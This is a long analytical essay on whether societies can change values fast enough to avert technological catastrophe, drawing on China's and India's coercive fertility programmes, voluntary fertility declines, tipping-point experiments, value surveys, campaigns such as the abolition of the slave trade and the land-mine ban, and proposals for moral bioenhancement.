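He rejected appeals to conscience for two reasons. First, people who respond to them have fewer children than people who ignore them, so if children take after their parents, each generation contains a smaller share of conscientious people. Second, people who refuse face open condemnation as bad citizens, while those who comply suspect that others secretly think them fools.

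The selection argument depends on how reliably children copy their parents' family size. Suppose half of all families have two children, half have three, and children always copy their parents. After five generations, about 12 per cent of families would still have two. But if one child in five from each group switches to the other family size, the share of two-child families settles at about 37 per cent. If two in five children from three-child families switch, and one in ten switches the other way, the share settles at about 71 per cent. Hardin wrote that his argument held whether attitudes pass through genes or upbringing. That is true only if children adopt their parents' attitudes about as reliably as they inherit eye colour, and family size in the twentieth century shows that they do not.

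Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". His model was taxation, which people accept because they know a voluntary system would favour those without a conscience. He didn't specify what the limits on childbearing should be. He too relied on a change in values, but only to win consent for the law. He said the problem required a "fundamental extension in morality", because people would first have to stop regarding the freedom to have children as an absolute right.

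Hardin's comparison of parents with herders is the weakest part of his argument. A herder profits from every extra cow, but parents provide most of the money and time a child needs, and they provide more of both when children go to school instead of working on a farm. Elinor Ostrom later showed that people who share a pasture or fishery often agree on their own limits. The world's population growth rate peaked in the 1960s, at about the time Hardin was writing.

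### China's birth limits

China's government came closest to imposing the limits Hardin wanted, but it never asked the people affected to agree. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) shows that compulsion began well before the one-child policy. In the early 1970s the government started a campaign called "later, longer, fewer". Women had to wait until 25 to marry in cities and 23 in the countryside. Couples had to leave at least four years between births and could have no more than two children in cities or three in the countryside.

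Birth-planning workers recorded each woman's contraceptive use and sometimes her menstrual cycle, and pressed women who became pregnant without permission to have abortions. Families who had the child anyway could lose the child's household registration, which gave access to ration coupons and schooling. A campaign that used quotas and threats of this kind is hard to describe as voluntary, though some experts say it largely was. The rise in the number of women sterilised, from 1.74 million in 1971 to 2.95 million in 1973, could partly reflect demand for contraception.

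China's total fertility rate more than halved in the 1970s, from 5.8 in 1970 to between 2.7 and 2.8 by the end of the decade, according to Goodkind (2017), *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions*. The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if a given year's birth rates lasted throughout her childbearing life.

China's leaders still wanted slower population growth because they hoped it would raise income per person. Song Jian, a missile scientist, gave them projections to support a stricter limit. *The Limits to Growth*, which Markley and Harman cited as support for their macro-problem, had influenced his group. *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2018) reports that one of his projections put China's population at 4.3 billion by 2080 without drastic birth control. That projection assumed that women would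 go on having three children each for a century.

China's one-child policy began in 1979 and 1980. In 1983, doctors performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilisations. The government then relaxed the rule to let most rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl. Despite this force, fertility fluctuated for most of the 1980s and began a lasting fall only at the end of the decade. By about 2015 it was perhaps 1.4 to 1.5 births per woman. On these figures, about 70 per cent of the decline since 1970 came before the one-child policy.

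### How many births the policy prevented

Chinese officials claimed that birth control had prevented 400 million births. The claim began with a government study in the late 1990s, which drew a straight line through the birth rates of 1950 to 1970 and extended it to 1998. The study credited birth control with the whole gap between the births this line implied and the actual births, 338 million. By 2006 officials had raised the number to 400 million, and in 2009 they moved the starting date from 1970 to 1980, which gave all the credit to the one-child policy.

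The official straight-line projection of China's birth rate declined far too slowly. Whyte and colleagues looked at 16 countries whose birth rates in 1970 had been close to China's. Without compulsory limits, their average birth rate fell from about 36 per thousand people in 1970 to 22 in 1998, when the projection for China was still above 28.

Goodkind accepted this criticism and used the 16 countries to make a full population projection. The result was larger than the official claim because it included the children that people who were never born would have had. The table compares his estimates with others.

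| Estimate by | What China might have followed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government study | Straight line from 1950–70 | 338 million fewer births, 1970–98 |
| Goodkind | Vietnam's fertility | 360 million fewer people by 2015 |
| Goodkind | Average of 16 countries | 520 million fewer people by 2015 |
| Gietel-Basten and colleagues | Weighted mix of countries | 85 million fewer people by 1979, no significant effect from the one-child policy |

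Goodkind credits 400 million of his 520 million to the one-child policy. He assumes that fertility would otherwise have rebounded from 2.8 to 4.0 in the 1980s, the level Taiwan had reached ten years after its own rate was 5.8. He has some good reasons to expect a rebound. Women who had delayed births might have wanted to catch up, and the end of collective farming made pregnancies harder to monitor and left parents more dependent on their children in old age. But fertility has risen that much in few countries. Wang and colleagues call his method "spreadsheet demography" and object that it ignores the effects of China's economic growth.

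Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019), in *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China*, tried to choose the comparison less subjectively. They built a "synthetic China" by weighting other countries so that the mixture matched China's fertility, income, schooling and other features before a policy began. They then estimated the policy's effect from the gap that opened afterwards. Their 90 per cent range for the effect of the 1973 policy was 60 to 94 million people. For the one-child policy, the synthetic population in 2015 was 70 million smaller than the real one, a difference they did not consider statistically significant.

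Most of the countries in the mixture had family planning programmes, so the 85 million is closer to what China's programme added to an ordinary one than to the effect of all birth control. The estimate for the one-child policy is less convincing, because South Korea, which had one of the fastest-growing economies in the world, makes up 75 per cent of the comparison. In a *Formal comment* on the study, Goodkind (2019) also points out that the researchers lacked full data for 123 countries, where fertility was on average more than one birth per woman higher than in the countries they included. He thinks extending their first synthetic China beyond 1979 would imply at least 700 million fewer people today.

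There is fairly strong evidence that compulsion sped up China's fertility decline in the 1970s. The effect of the one-child policy could be anything from almost nothing to several hundred million fewer people, depending on what parents would have done in the 1980s without it. Parents in areas with fines twice as high had 0.3 to 0.4 fewer children, so the policy probably prevented some births. But a two-child limit might have had much the same effect. Yicheng, a county in Shanxi province that was allowed to keep a two-child limit, grew more slowly than the country as a whole between 1982 and 2000, although migration may explain part of the difference.

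### Sterilisation in India

India used force on a large scale for a much shorter time. In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency, jailed opponents and censored the press. In April 1976 her government announced a population policy that allowed states to make sterilisation compulsory. Karan Singh, the minister responsible, had told a United Nations conference two years earlier that development was the best contraceptive, but he now argued that India could not wait for development. Gandhi's son Sanjay, who held no government office, pushed the sterilisation campaign hardest.

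No Indian state brought a compulsory sterilisation law into force, but quotas had a similar effect. Teachers, police officers and other public employees had to bring in a set number of people for sterilisation and could lose pay if they failed. Some officials withheld rations, licences or housing from men who refused. Doctors sterilised more than 8 million people in the year to March 1977, most of them men, which was about three times as many as the year before. The Shah Commission, which later investigated the Emergency, recorded 1,774 deaths linked to sterilisation and more than 500 complaints that an unmarried person had been sterilised.

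Gandhi called an election for March 1977 and lost both the government and her own seat. Voters resented the arrests and censorship as well as the sterilisation drive, but her party did worst in the northern states where the drive had been harshest. Hardin had required that a majority agree to the coercion, but most Indian voters rejected the government that imposed it.

Doctors performed fewer than a million sterilisations the following year, and vasectomies never returned to their earlier numbers. The programme shifted to sterilising women, for whom the operation is more complicated and riskier. Surgeons kept operating in crowded temporary camps for decades. In November 2014, at least 13 women died after operations in the state of Chhattisgarh, where one surgeon had operated on more than 80 women in a few hours. India's fertility still fell, from about 5 children per woman in the mid-1970s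 to 2.0 in the national survey of 2019 to 2021, and nearly all of the decline came after the Emergency.

### Kerala and Matlab

The economist Amartya Sen used Kerala, a state in south-west India, to question whether China had needed coercion to lower its fertility. According to his *Development as Freedom* (1999), China had 2.8 births per woman and Kerala had 3.0 in 1979, when the one-child policy began. By 1991 the rate was 2.0 in China and 1.8 in Kerala. Kerala was poor, but nearly all its young women could read and few of its infants died. Parents who expect their children to survive need fewer births to have the family they want, and educated women have more say in how many children they have. Sen added that China had also invested in health and girls' schooling, so its fertility would probably have fallen even without the policy.

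| Place and period | Main approach | Fertility at start and end | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1970–79 | Compulsory limits | 5.8 to 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Kerala, 1971–79 | Education, health care, contraception | 4.1 to 3.0 | 0.14 |
| China, 1979–91 | One-child policy | 2.8 to 2.0 | 0.07 |
| Kerala, 1979–91 | Education, health care, contraception | 3.0 to 1.8 | 0.10 |

Sen's comparison is convincing for the years after 1979, but it leaves out the 1970s, when China's fertility fell more than twice as fast as Kerala's. People in Kerala also faced official pressure. In July 1971, one camp in the state's Ernakulam district sterilised about 63,000 people, nearly all of them men, and gave them money and gifts.

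Fertility can also fall fast without compulsory limits on births. Iran's fell from about 6.5 births per woman in the mid-1980s to about 2 in 2000, an average of 0.3 a year. The government offered free contraception, religious leaders approved of it, and many more girls went to school. The only pressure was a 1993 law that withdrew some benefits from families for a fourth or later child.

A trial in Matlab, a rural part of Bangladesh, measured how far contraception alone could lower fertility in a very poor place. In October 1977 a research centre in Dhaka began sending trained local women to visit each married woman in about 70 villages every two weeks. These workers offered a choice of contraceptives and dealt with side effects. A similar number of villages had only the ordinary government service. Contraceptive use in the programme villages rose from less than 10 per cent to about a third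 within two years. The economists Shareen Joshi and Paul Schultz later found that fertility there was about 15 per cent lower than in the other villages by 1982 and the gap lasted until 1996.

The researchers did not assign villages at random, and they later added vaccination and other health care, so contraception may not explain the whole difference. The visits also cost far more per woman than the government service. Still, nobody compelled the women, so many of them must have wanted fewer births than they were having. The economist Lant Pritchett argued in 1994 that the number of children women want explains about 90 per cent of the difference in fertility between countries, which would mean that contraceptive services have little effect. The results from Matlab suggest he underestimated that effect, but fertility also fell substantially in the comparison villages, where women increasingly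 wanted smaller families.

### A measured effect of television

Brazil offers a way to measure how culture changes the number of children people want. Fertility there fell from 6.3 births per woman in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000, although the government had no programme to reduce it. Over the same period, the Globo television network spread across the country, broadcasting evening serials called *novelas*. In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea examined 115 *novelas*. Among the leading female characters under 50, 72 per cent had no children and 21 per cent had only one.

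Globo's signal reached different places in different years, so the researchers could use census data from 1970 to 1991 to compare women's births before and after it arrived with births in places still without it. Access to the signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by about half a percentage point, or 5 per cent of the average. This was about the same effect as 1.6 more years of schooling. The effect was larger among poorer women, who were less likely to learn about other ways of life from books and newspapers.

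Births did not fall in the years just before Globo's signal arrived, as they might have if the network had expanded first into places where fertility was about to fall anyway. A rival network that showed mostly imported programmes had no similar effect, and parents in areas with Globo were much more likely to name their babies after characters in that year's serials. This is good evidence that stories changed behaviour. But the effect is small compared with the whole decline, and the writers were trying to attract viewers, not to reduce the population.

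### Fertility in 2026

Hardin's fear of endless growth has given way to concern about decline. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Fécondité mondiale* (2026), citing United Nations estimates, counts 136 countries and territories with fertility below 2.1 children per woman, up from four in 1950. This is the usual replacement level, at which a population eventually stops growing. The ten largest economies, including India, are all below replacement level.

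Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level in 2026. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, whose study appears in Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, put global replacement at about 2.20 births per woman, because death rates and sex ratios differ between countries. They estimate that fertility in 2026 is at most 2.19, while the UN figure is 2.23. They acknowledge that the difference may be measurement error. They report much lower fertility in some poorer countries, with 0.87 in Thailand and 1.01 in Colombia in 2025. They expect world population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, whereas the United Nations (2024) expected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

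China's government now tries to raise the number of births instead of limiting it. It allowed two children from 2015 and three from 2021, and in July 2025 it announced a subsidy of 3,600 yuan (about 500 dollars) a year for each child under three. Since January 2026 it has taxed contraceptives at 13 per cent. Yet only 7.92 million babies were born in 2025, and the birth rate was the lowest since records began in 1949, according to AFP's *China's birth rate falls to lowest on record* (2026). Births were 17 per cent lower than in 2024, and demographers put fertility at around 1 child per woman, as India TV's *China's population falls for fourth straight year, births plunge 17% in 2025* reports.

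Most babies born in 2025 were conceived before the announcement, so it is too early to say that the subsidy has failed. The year's payments had reached 25.16 million people by July 2026, according to the Chinese news service Yicai in *中国人口出生率再次回落，新生男孩仍比女孩多* (2026). Experience elsewhere is discouraging. Singapore has committed close to 5.5 billion US dollars to marriage and parenthood in its 2026 financial year, but its fertility rate fell from 0.97 to 0.87 in 2025, according to bne IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

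Low fertility after the limits ended suggests that most Chinese parents no longer want large families. It does not show what they would have wanted in 1985, and Goodkind thinks the programme itself changed their preferences. The limits more clearly contributed to a surplus of boys, because parents who wanted a son and could have only one or two children had a stronger reason to abort girls. Yicai reports that 111.5 boys were born for every 100 girls in 2025, compared with a normal range of 103 to 107. The limits were not the only cause, since South Korea had a similar imbalance around 1990 without them.

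### From family size to dangerous technology

These cases show that hundreds of millions of people can start having fewer children without the state forcing them to, which counts against Hardin's belief that voluntary restraint defeats itself. They also show that force can speed up the change, as it did in China in the 1970s, but that adding more force does not always speed it up further. They are much weaker evidence that cultural change could prevent a technological catastrophe.

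Parents had their own reasons to want smaller families, which left them with more money and time. Schooling and contraception helped them do something that was already becoming attractive. But a government that gives up a weapon, or a company that delays a profitable product, may end up worse off. Laboratory safety is more like fertility decline, because accidents usually harm laboratory workers first, so they have their own reason to be careful.

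The fertility declines also took between ten and forty years, and the slower pace in some countries did not cause a disaster. The vulnerabilities Bostrom describes might leave only months or days to respond.

Fertility is also an average, so a few dissenters hardly affect it. If 99 per cent of couples have two children and the other 1 per cent have six, the average rises only from 2 to 2.04. A norm against making a lethal pathogen could fail even if 99 per cent of people accepted it, because 1 per cent of 180,000 trained biologists is 1,800 people.

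## How values change and how far they can be steered

A norm against making a lethal pathogen would have to reach almost everyone able to make one, and hold even when someone had a strong reason to break it. Sociologists and political scientists have studied how norms of this kind spread. New behaviour can spread through a crowd in minutes, but a society's values may change only as one generation replaces another.

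### When people wait for one another

Many people will do something only once enough others are doing it. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) represents this by giving each person a threshold, the share of a group that must act before that person joins in. At that point, the advantages of joining begin to outweigh the disadvantages for that person.

His example is a crowd of 100 people in a square. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, the next has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins because one person is rioting, the third joins because two are, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. The first person still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so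 nobody joins.

In general, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share acting at time t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried a bell-shaped distribution of thresholds with an average of 25. When the standard deviation is below about 12.2, only about six people out of 100 or fewer end up acting. Just above that value, nearly everyone does. Two communities with the same average attitude can therefore behave in opposite ways, and a survey of average attitudes may give no warning that a norm is about to spread or collapse.

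Real crowds are probably less sensitive to one missing person. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated groups of 100 at Granovetter's critical point. When people followed their thresholds exactly, the behaviour spread to nearly everyone in only a quarter of the groups. When people occasionally acted too early or held back too long, it spread to everyone in all of them, because those who acted early filled the gaps. Groups of ten remained unpredictable.

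Granovetter took people's preferences as given, so his model does not explain where new values come from. It does suggest that telling people what others already think can be an easy way to change behaviour. The economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott tried this in Saudi Arabia and published the results in 2020. Most of the young married men they surveyed in Riyadh privately accepted women working outside the home, but underestimated how many other men agreed. Men who learned the true figure were about a third more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service.

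The model also shows how a moratorium could collapse. A laboratory that would never be the first to abandon it might do so after two others had. If a few impatient laboratories resumed work early, others could follow until nobody observed the moratorium, even though most had wanted it to continue. Macy and Evtushenko found that random early action has a stronger effect in larger groups, which suggests that a moratorium becomes harder to maintain as more laboratories become able to do the work.

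### How large a determined minority has to be

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) measured how many people it takes to change a convention if they keep to a new practice however few others follow it. The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software paired the members of a group at random and showed each pair a picture of a face, and both people typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Members didn't know the size of their group or what other pairs had chosen, but every group soon settled on one name.

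The researchers then added people who always used a different name. In the five groups where this minority made up less than 25 per cent, on average only 6 per cent of the other members were using that name at the end. In the five groups where it made up between 25 and 31 per cent, most of the other members switched. The minority in one of the groups that switched was only one person larger than in one of the groups that did not.

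A simplified calculation shows why the change is so abrupt. Participants behaved roughly as if they remembered their last 12 or so partners and chose the name most of them had used. If 15 per cent of the group always uses the new name and everyone else uses the old one, the chance that at least seven of someone's last 12 partners used the new name is about 0.07 per cent. If the minority is 25 per cent, the chance is 1.4 per cent, about 20 times as high. Each person who switches then makes it more likely that others will.

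Centola and colleagues do not expect 25 per cent to be a universal figure. Earlier theoretical work suggested 10 per cent, while observers of women in corporate leadership suggested 30 or 40. People also have emotional ties to real customs, but not to an invented name. Adding a bias towards the old convention to the researchers' model only slightly increased the size of the minority needed, but they did not test this on people.

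A more important difference for dangerous technology lies in the incentives. In the naming game, everyone earns more by doing what others do, so a new convention sustains itself once most people have adopted it. But a state that secretly builds a weapon while others abstain may gain an advantage. The experiment is reasonable evidence about safety practices that work better when everyone shares them, such as a common format for reporting laboratory accidents, but poor evidence about practices where cheating is rewarded. Even in three or four of the successful groups, the new name did not necessarily win over everybody. With minorities of 25 to 27 per cent, between 72 and 100 per cent of the others had adopted it by the end.

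The aims of a determined minority can also be bad. Centola and colleagues mention evidence that the Chinese government organises people to post on social media under false identities and steer discussion away from grievances.

### Waiting for a new generation

Ronald Inglehart, an American political scientist, proposed in 1971 that prosperity changes values after a long delay. He argued that people give priority to whatever is scarce, so those who grow up hungry or in danger care most about security. He also argued that people keep much of the outlook they formed before adulthood. If both are true, the values of a society that becomes rich and safe will change mainly as younger people replace older ones.

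Inglehart asked people to choose among four goals for their country. He classed those who chose order and stable prices as materialists, and those who chose free speech and more say in government as postmaterialists. In 1970, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about four to one in six Western European countries. By the mid-2000s, the two groups were about equal in size.

Generational replacement changes average values slowly, even when the generations differ greatly. If adult life lasts 60 years, about 1.7 per cent of adults are new each year. If these newcomers score 0.2 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 than the people who die, the national average rises by about 0.003 a year and takes 30 years to rise by 0.1.

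Christian Welzel, a German political scientist who worked with Inglehart, extended the theory to what he calls emancipative values, which emphasise freedom of choice and equal opportunities. QoG's *Emancipative Values Index*, an entry in a research database on the quality of government, describes how he measures them. He uses 12 questions from the World Values Survey, which has interviewed people in many countries since 1981:

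- **Reproductive choice:** acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality.
- **Gender equality:** support for women's equal access to education, jobs and political power.
- **Voice:** priority for free speech and for people's say in national, local and workplace decisions.
- **Autonomy:** whether people want children to learn independence and imagination instead of obedience.

The average of the four groups gives a score from 0 to 1. In *Why the Future Is Democratic* (2021), Welzel argues that these values are rising in every region as living conditions improve, though at different speeds. He expects this to eventually put pressure on authoritarian governments, but does not claim that any particular country will become democratic.

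*Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted* (2022), a critique in the same journal, compares the actual survey scores. Countries that were already democracies in 1995 became more emancipative. But in 29 other countries with at least 15 years of data, the average score rose only from 0.35 to 0.36, and the score fell in eight of them.

| Country | First survey | Latest survey |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 0.29 | 0.43 |
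| Brazil | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Vietnam | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| China | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Egypt | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Bangladesh | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Kyrgyzstan | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Average of 29 countries | 0.35 | 0.36 |

Welzel's charts show a steadier rise because they include estimates of past values. According to the critique, he attributes all the differences between young and old people to when they grew up, then adds an upward adjustment for each passing year. The critics object that this method would produce a rising line from any data. The method also implies that Iranians became more progressive during the first decade of the Islamic Republic, and that Saudi Arabia today is more liberal than Sweden was between the world wars.

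The critics are right that such estimates can't be used to test the theory they were derived from. A flat average doesn't prove that the generations are alike, since a war or recession can make people of all ages more conservative for a time and hide a difference between generations. Welzel's reply, *Why the Future Is (Still) Democratic*, maintains that a global generational shift is under way. But if short-term events can offset the effect of that shift on average values for 20 years or more, nobody can count on it to change those values before a dangerous technology arrives.

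The index has also predicted political change poorly so far. The critics identified 37 countries whose values in 2013 suggested they would become more democratic. By 2020, seven had, and nine had become less democratic. Seven years is a short test of a theory about generations, but long enough to matter for technology. Boris Sokolov, a Russian sociologist, also found that the index does not measure the same thing in every country and region, which makes comparisons between countries less reliable than comparisons within one.

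None of the index's 12 questions is about risk or technology, so a person could get the highest possible score and still see nothing wrong with publishing the recipe for a pathogen. The index is more useful for judging how people might react to close surveillance.

A society's values can change faster than its generations turn over. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who thought the law should recognise same-sex marriage rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 71 per cent in 2022. Many people must have changed their minds, because fewer than half of American adults in 2022 had joined the adult population since 1996. New adults replacing those who died could explain the whole rise only if nearly all the people who died had been opponents and nearly all the newcomers were supporters.

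### Campaigns for a new norm

Activists try to bring about such changes deliberately. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes how a norm among states develops in three stages. First, "norm entrepreneurs" persuade a few governments to adopt it. If enough do, others join in a cascade because they want to be respectable members of international society. Finally, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it, as they have with women's right to vote.

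By one estimate, a norm rarely starts to spread rapidly among states until about a third of them have adopted it. The modern campaign for women's suffrage began at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848, but by 1930 only 20 countries had given women the vote, each after strong pressure from women's organisations at home. Another 48 or so followed in the next 20 years, some without any domestic campaign. In the campaign against land mines, about 60 governments supported a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

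It matters which states adopt a norm, as well as how many. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. France and Britain both produced land mines, so their support in 1997 counted for more than that of a country that had none. The United States refused to join the ban, but it still spread and protected people in the countries that observed it. For an easily made weapon that could kill billions, almost every state would be critical.

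Finnemore and Sikkink report evidence that campaigns for new norms succeed more often when they concern bodily harm to innocent people or equality before the law, especially when the harm has an obvious cause. The temperance campaign had many of the same organisers as the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage, but it never reached a tipping point. Technological catastrophe would involve bodily harm on a vast scale, but it has not happened yet, so there are no victims to describe it. A new norm also spreads more easily if it resembles an old one. The taboo on chemical weapons, for instance, drew on an older prohibition of poison.

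Professional training could help with the last stage. Medical schools teach doctors to value life, and armies train soldiers to risk their own lives. Biologists are a much smaller group than the public, and most of them train at universities, so a norm about dangerous research could reach them sooner than a change in general values would.

### The abolition of the slave trade

The best-known organised campaign began in London in May 1787, when 12 men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee to end the British slave trade. Thomas Clarkson travelled from port to port collecting evidence from sailors. The committee distributed a diagram of the slave ship Brookes, which showed people packed side by side on its decks, and many supporters stopped eating sugar grown by slaves. In 1792 about 390,000 people signed petitions to Parliament.

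The House of Commons voted that year to end the trade gradually, but the House of Lords delayed, and war with revolutionary France made reformers look dangerous. Parliament banned the trade in 1807. It did not pass an act to end slavery in most of the empire until 1833, and that act paid £20 million to the owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. Other countries' ships carried about three million more Africans across the Atlantic after 1807, despite British treaties and naval patrols.

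Historians disagree about how much the campaign contributed to abolition. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up the slave trade when its Caribbean colonies were losing economic importance. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the trade and the sugar colonies were still growing when Parliament acted. His evidence makes it hard to explain abolition by profit alone, though business interests could still have affected its timing.

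Christopher Leslie Brown argued in *Moral Capital* (2006) that the British abolition movement might never have become powerful without the American Revolution. Losing the colonies made many Britons question their country's moral standing, and opposing the slave trade offered a way to restore it. American independence also separated the planters of the American South from those of the Caribbean, who could otherwise have lobbied Parliament together. The philosopher William MacAskill relies partly on Brown's work when he argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that slavery could plausibly have remained widespread into modern times.

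Some evidence suggests that abolition would have happened anyway. Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual emancipation in 1780, seven years before the London committee met, and Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rebelled in 1791 and won their freedom. These events were not fully independent, since Quakers in Pennsylvania and London exchanged letters and pamphlets. But the Dutch, who had one of the most commercially advanced economies in Europe, never developed a comparable popular movement and kept slavery in their Caribbean colonies until 1863.

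This makes it likely that campaigners changed when and how abolition happened. We can't tell from a single history whether slavery would otherwise have lasted another 50 years or another 200. In either case, steering values could still help avoid a catastrophe, because a safety norm adopted 50 years earlier might be in place before the catastrophe happens.

### Whether values can keep up with technology

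Campaigners have little role in Inglehart's theory of value change. Welzel writes that once living conditions improve, emancipative values can spread without an organised strategy. Willis Harman made a similar point in 1972, when he said that a transformation was either under way or it was not. Finnemore and Sikkink, by contrast, say that people actively build norms. The two claims are compatible if they apply to different things. A general preference for freedom may follow from schooling and security, while a rule against a particular weapon needs someone to propose it. Building specific norms is more promising for safety because it can be faster and advocates can choose the target.

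| Start | Result | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Seneca Falls convention, 1848 | Women's suffrage in 20 countries, 1930 | 82 |
| London abolition committee, 1787 | British ban on the slave trade, 1807 | 20 |
| International campaign against land mines, 1992 | Treaty, 1997 | 5 |
| Discovery of nuclear fission, 1938 | First atomic bomb, 1945 | 7 |
| CRISPR gene editing, 2012 | First babies with edited genomes, 2018 | 6 |

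The land-mine campaign was as fast as the two technologies in the table, but armies had used mines for generations before it began, the effects on civilians were visible, and many governments could do without the weapons. Campaigners against a new technology would have to start before anyone had seen the damage, as the scientists who oppose mirror life have done. All three campaigns also succeeded, and an average that included temperance and other failures would be worse.

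Robin Hanson, the economist who asked for evidence that small groups are becoming deadlier, doubts that culture is changing in a safe direction. In essays since 2023, including *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), he argues that cultures once improved much as species do. There were thousands of small peasant cultures, and famine, disease and war eliminated many whose customs worked badly. Trade and media have since merged most of them into a few large cultures, which wealth and peace protect from failure. Meanwhile, activists and young people change norms faster than before. Firms still compete, so technology and business methods keep improving. But a society's basic shared values can be tested only against those of other societies, and Hanson thinks too few societies remain.

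If a culture's values take one random step each generation, after 25 generations they will typically be about five steps from where they began. If competition also pulls them a fifth of the way back to the starting point each generation, they will typically stay within about 1.7 steps of it. Hanson's main example of drift is low fertility, which he expects to shrink the world's population and slow innovation until insular groups with large families, such as the Amish, take over.

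One reply is that cultural change isn't random. Welzel sees the shift towards freedom as a normal response to safer and richer lives. He also points out that fascism and Soviet communism failed in competition with democracy, which suggests that selection between societies continued well into the twentieth century. People can also notice that a custom is causing harm and change it before their society collapses. Governments are trying to do this with low fertility, so far with little success.

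One can also reject Hanson's standard. He calls a culture adaptive if it survives and spreads, but some adaptive cultures have been cruel. The same ability to change values without first losing a war let Britain abandon a profitable slave trade. Hanson can answer that a culture's kindness is lost if the culture dies out. His argument is more convincing as a warning that a new value's popularity is no evidence that it works than as a forecast of where values are heading.

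Stronger competition between cultures would be a poor way to learn restraint with dangerous technology, because selection works only if somebody survives to copy the better example. When a village farmed badly and starved, its neighbours learned from the result, but a society that released a deadly pathogen could kill its neighbours as well.

MacAskill is more hopeful that values can be steered, at least at certain moments. He compares history to molten glass, which a glassblower can shape until it cools and sets. In China before 221 BC, Confucians, Legalists, Daoists and others competed for influence. The Qin dynasty adopted Legalism, which favoured strict laws and harsh punishment, but the dynasty soon fell, and the Han dynasty promoted Confucianism instead. Confucian teaching then shaped Chinese government, with interruptions, for most of the next two thousand years. MacAskill concludes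 that people should work on values while they can still change, and warns that future technology could make some values permanent.

MacAskill's example shows that an early choice can have very long-lasting effects. It is weaker evidence of a regular pattern, because Buddhism and Daoism gained ground for centuries after the Han dynasty fell, and seemingly fixed attitudes, such as those towards homosexuality, have changed within a few decades. Formative moments are also much easier for historians to identify once they have passed. His advice remains sensible for new technologies, which, as David Collingridge argued, are easiest to redirect early.

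### Reaching everyone and resisting temptation

If a single person or government could cause the catastrophe, a norm against it has to last as well as reach nearly everyone. Suppose each of the nine states with nuclear weapons has a 99 per cent chance of keeping a norm against using them in any given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all nine keep it for 50 years is 0.99^450, or about 1 per cent. The chance rises to 64 per cent if each state is 99.9 per cent reliable, and to 96 per cent at 99.99 per cent. Real decisions are not independent, since one state's use of the bomb could tempt or frighten the others, but the calculation shows that a norm each state is very likely to keep in any one year can still be likely to fail within decades.

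A norm is easiest to keep when it requires little sacrifice. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the land-mine treaty because they feared an attack by Russia. All five had joined it freely and still accepted that mines were harmful, but they judged that their security had become more important than the ban.

Britain's action against the slave trade is better evidence that a norm can survive heavy losses. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that Britain lost nearly 2 per cent of its national income a year for 60 years, as well as about 5,000 lives. They argue that it persisted partly because several governments needed the support of religious voters and members of Parliament. However, those governments gave up money and trade, and never had to choose between the norm and their country's survival.

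## Proposals to improve moral motives directly

Moral campaigns usually take decades, and even the successful ones leave some people unmoved. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think such campaigns are too slow now that humans have nuclear weapons. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012) they argue that people should also look for ways to strengthen moral motives with drugs, genetic changes or brain devices, which they call moral bioenhancement. They want to prevent "ultimate harm", an event that would make worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Ultimate harm is much worse than devastation in Bostrom's sense, but most of their argument applies to both.

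### The argument of *Unfit for the Future*

The argument begins with human evolution. In *Moral Enhancement* (2012), an article drawn from the book, Savulescu and Persson write that for most of human history people lived in groups of no more than about 150 and had only primitive tools. In such a group it was enough to care about family and friends, distrust strangers and think about the near future. People also came to feel much less responsible for harm that many people caused together than for harm they caused alone. These habits are now dangerous. Billions of people emit carbon dioxide, but each emits too little to feel guilty about it, and many of the victims live far away or are not yet born.

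The evolutionary explanation is hard to test, but the argument does not depend on it. *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* points out that what ultimately matters is whether a disposition is undesirable and whether people can change it, not where it came from.

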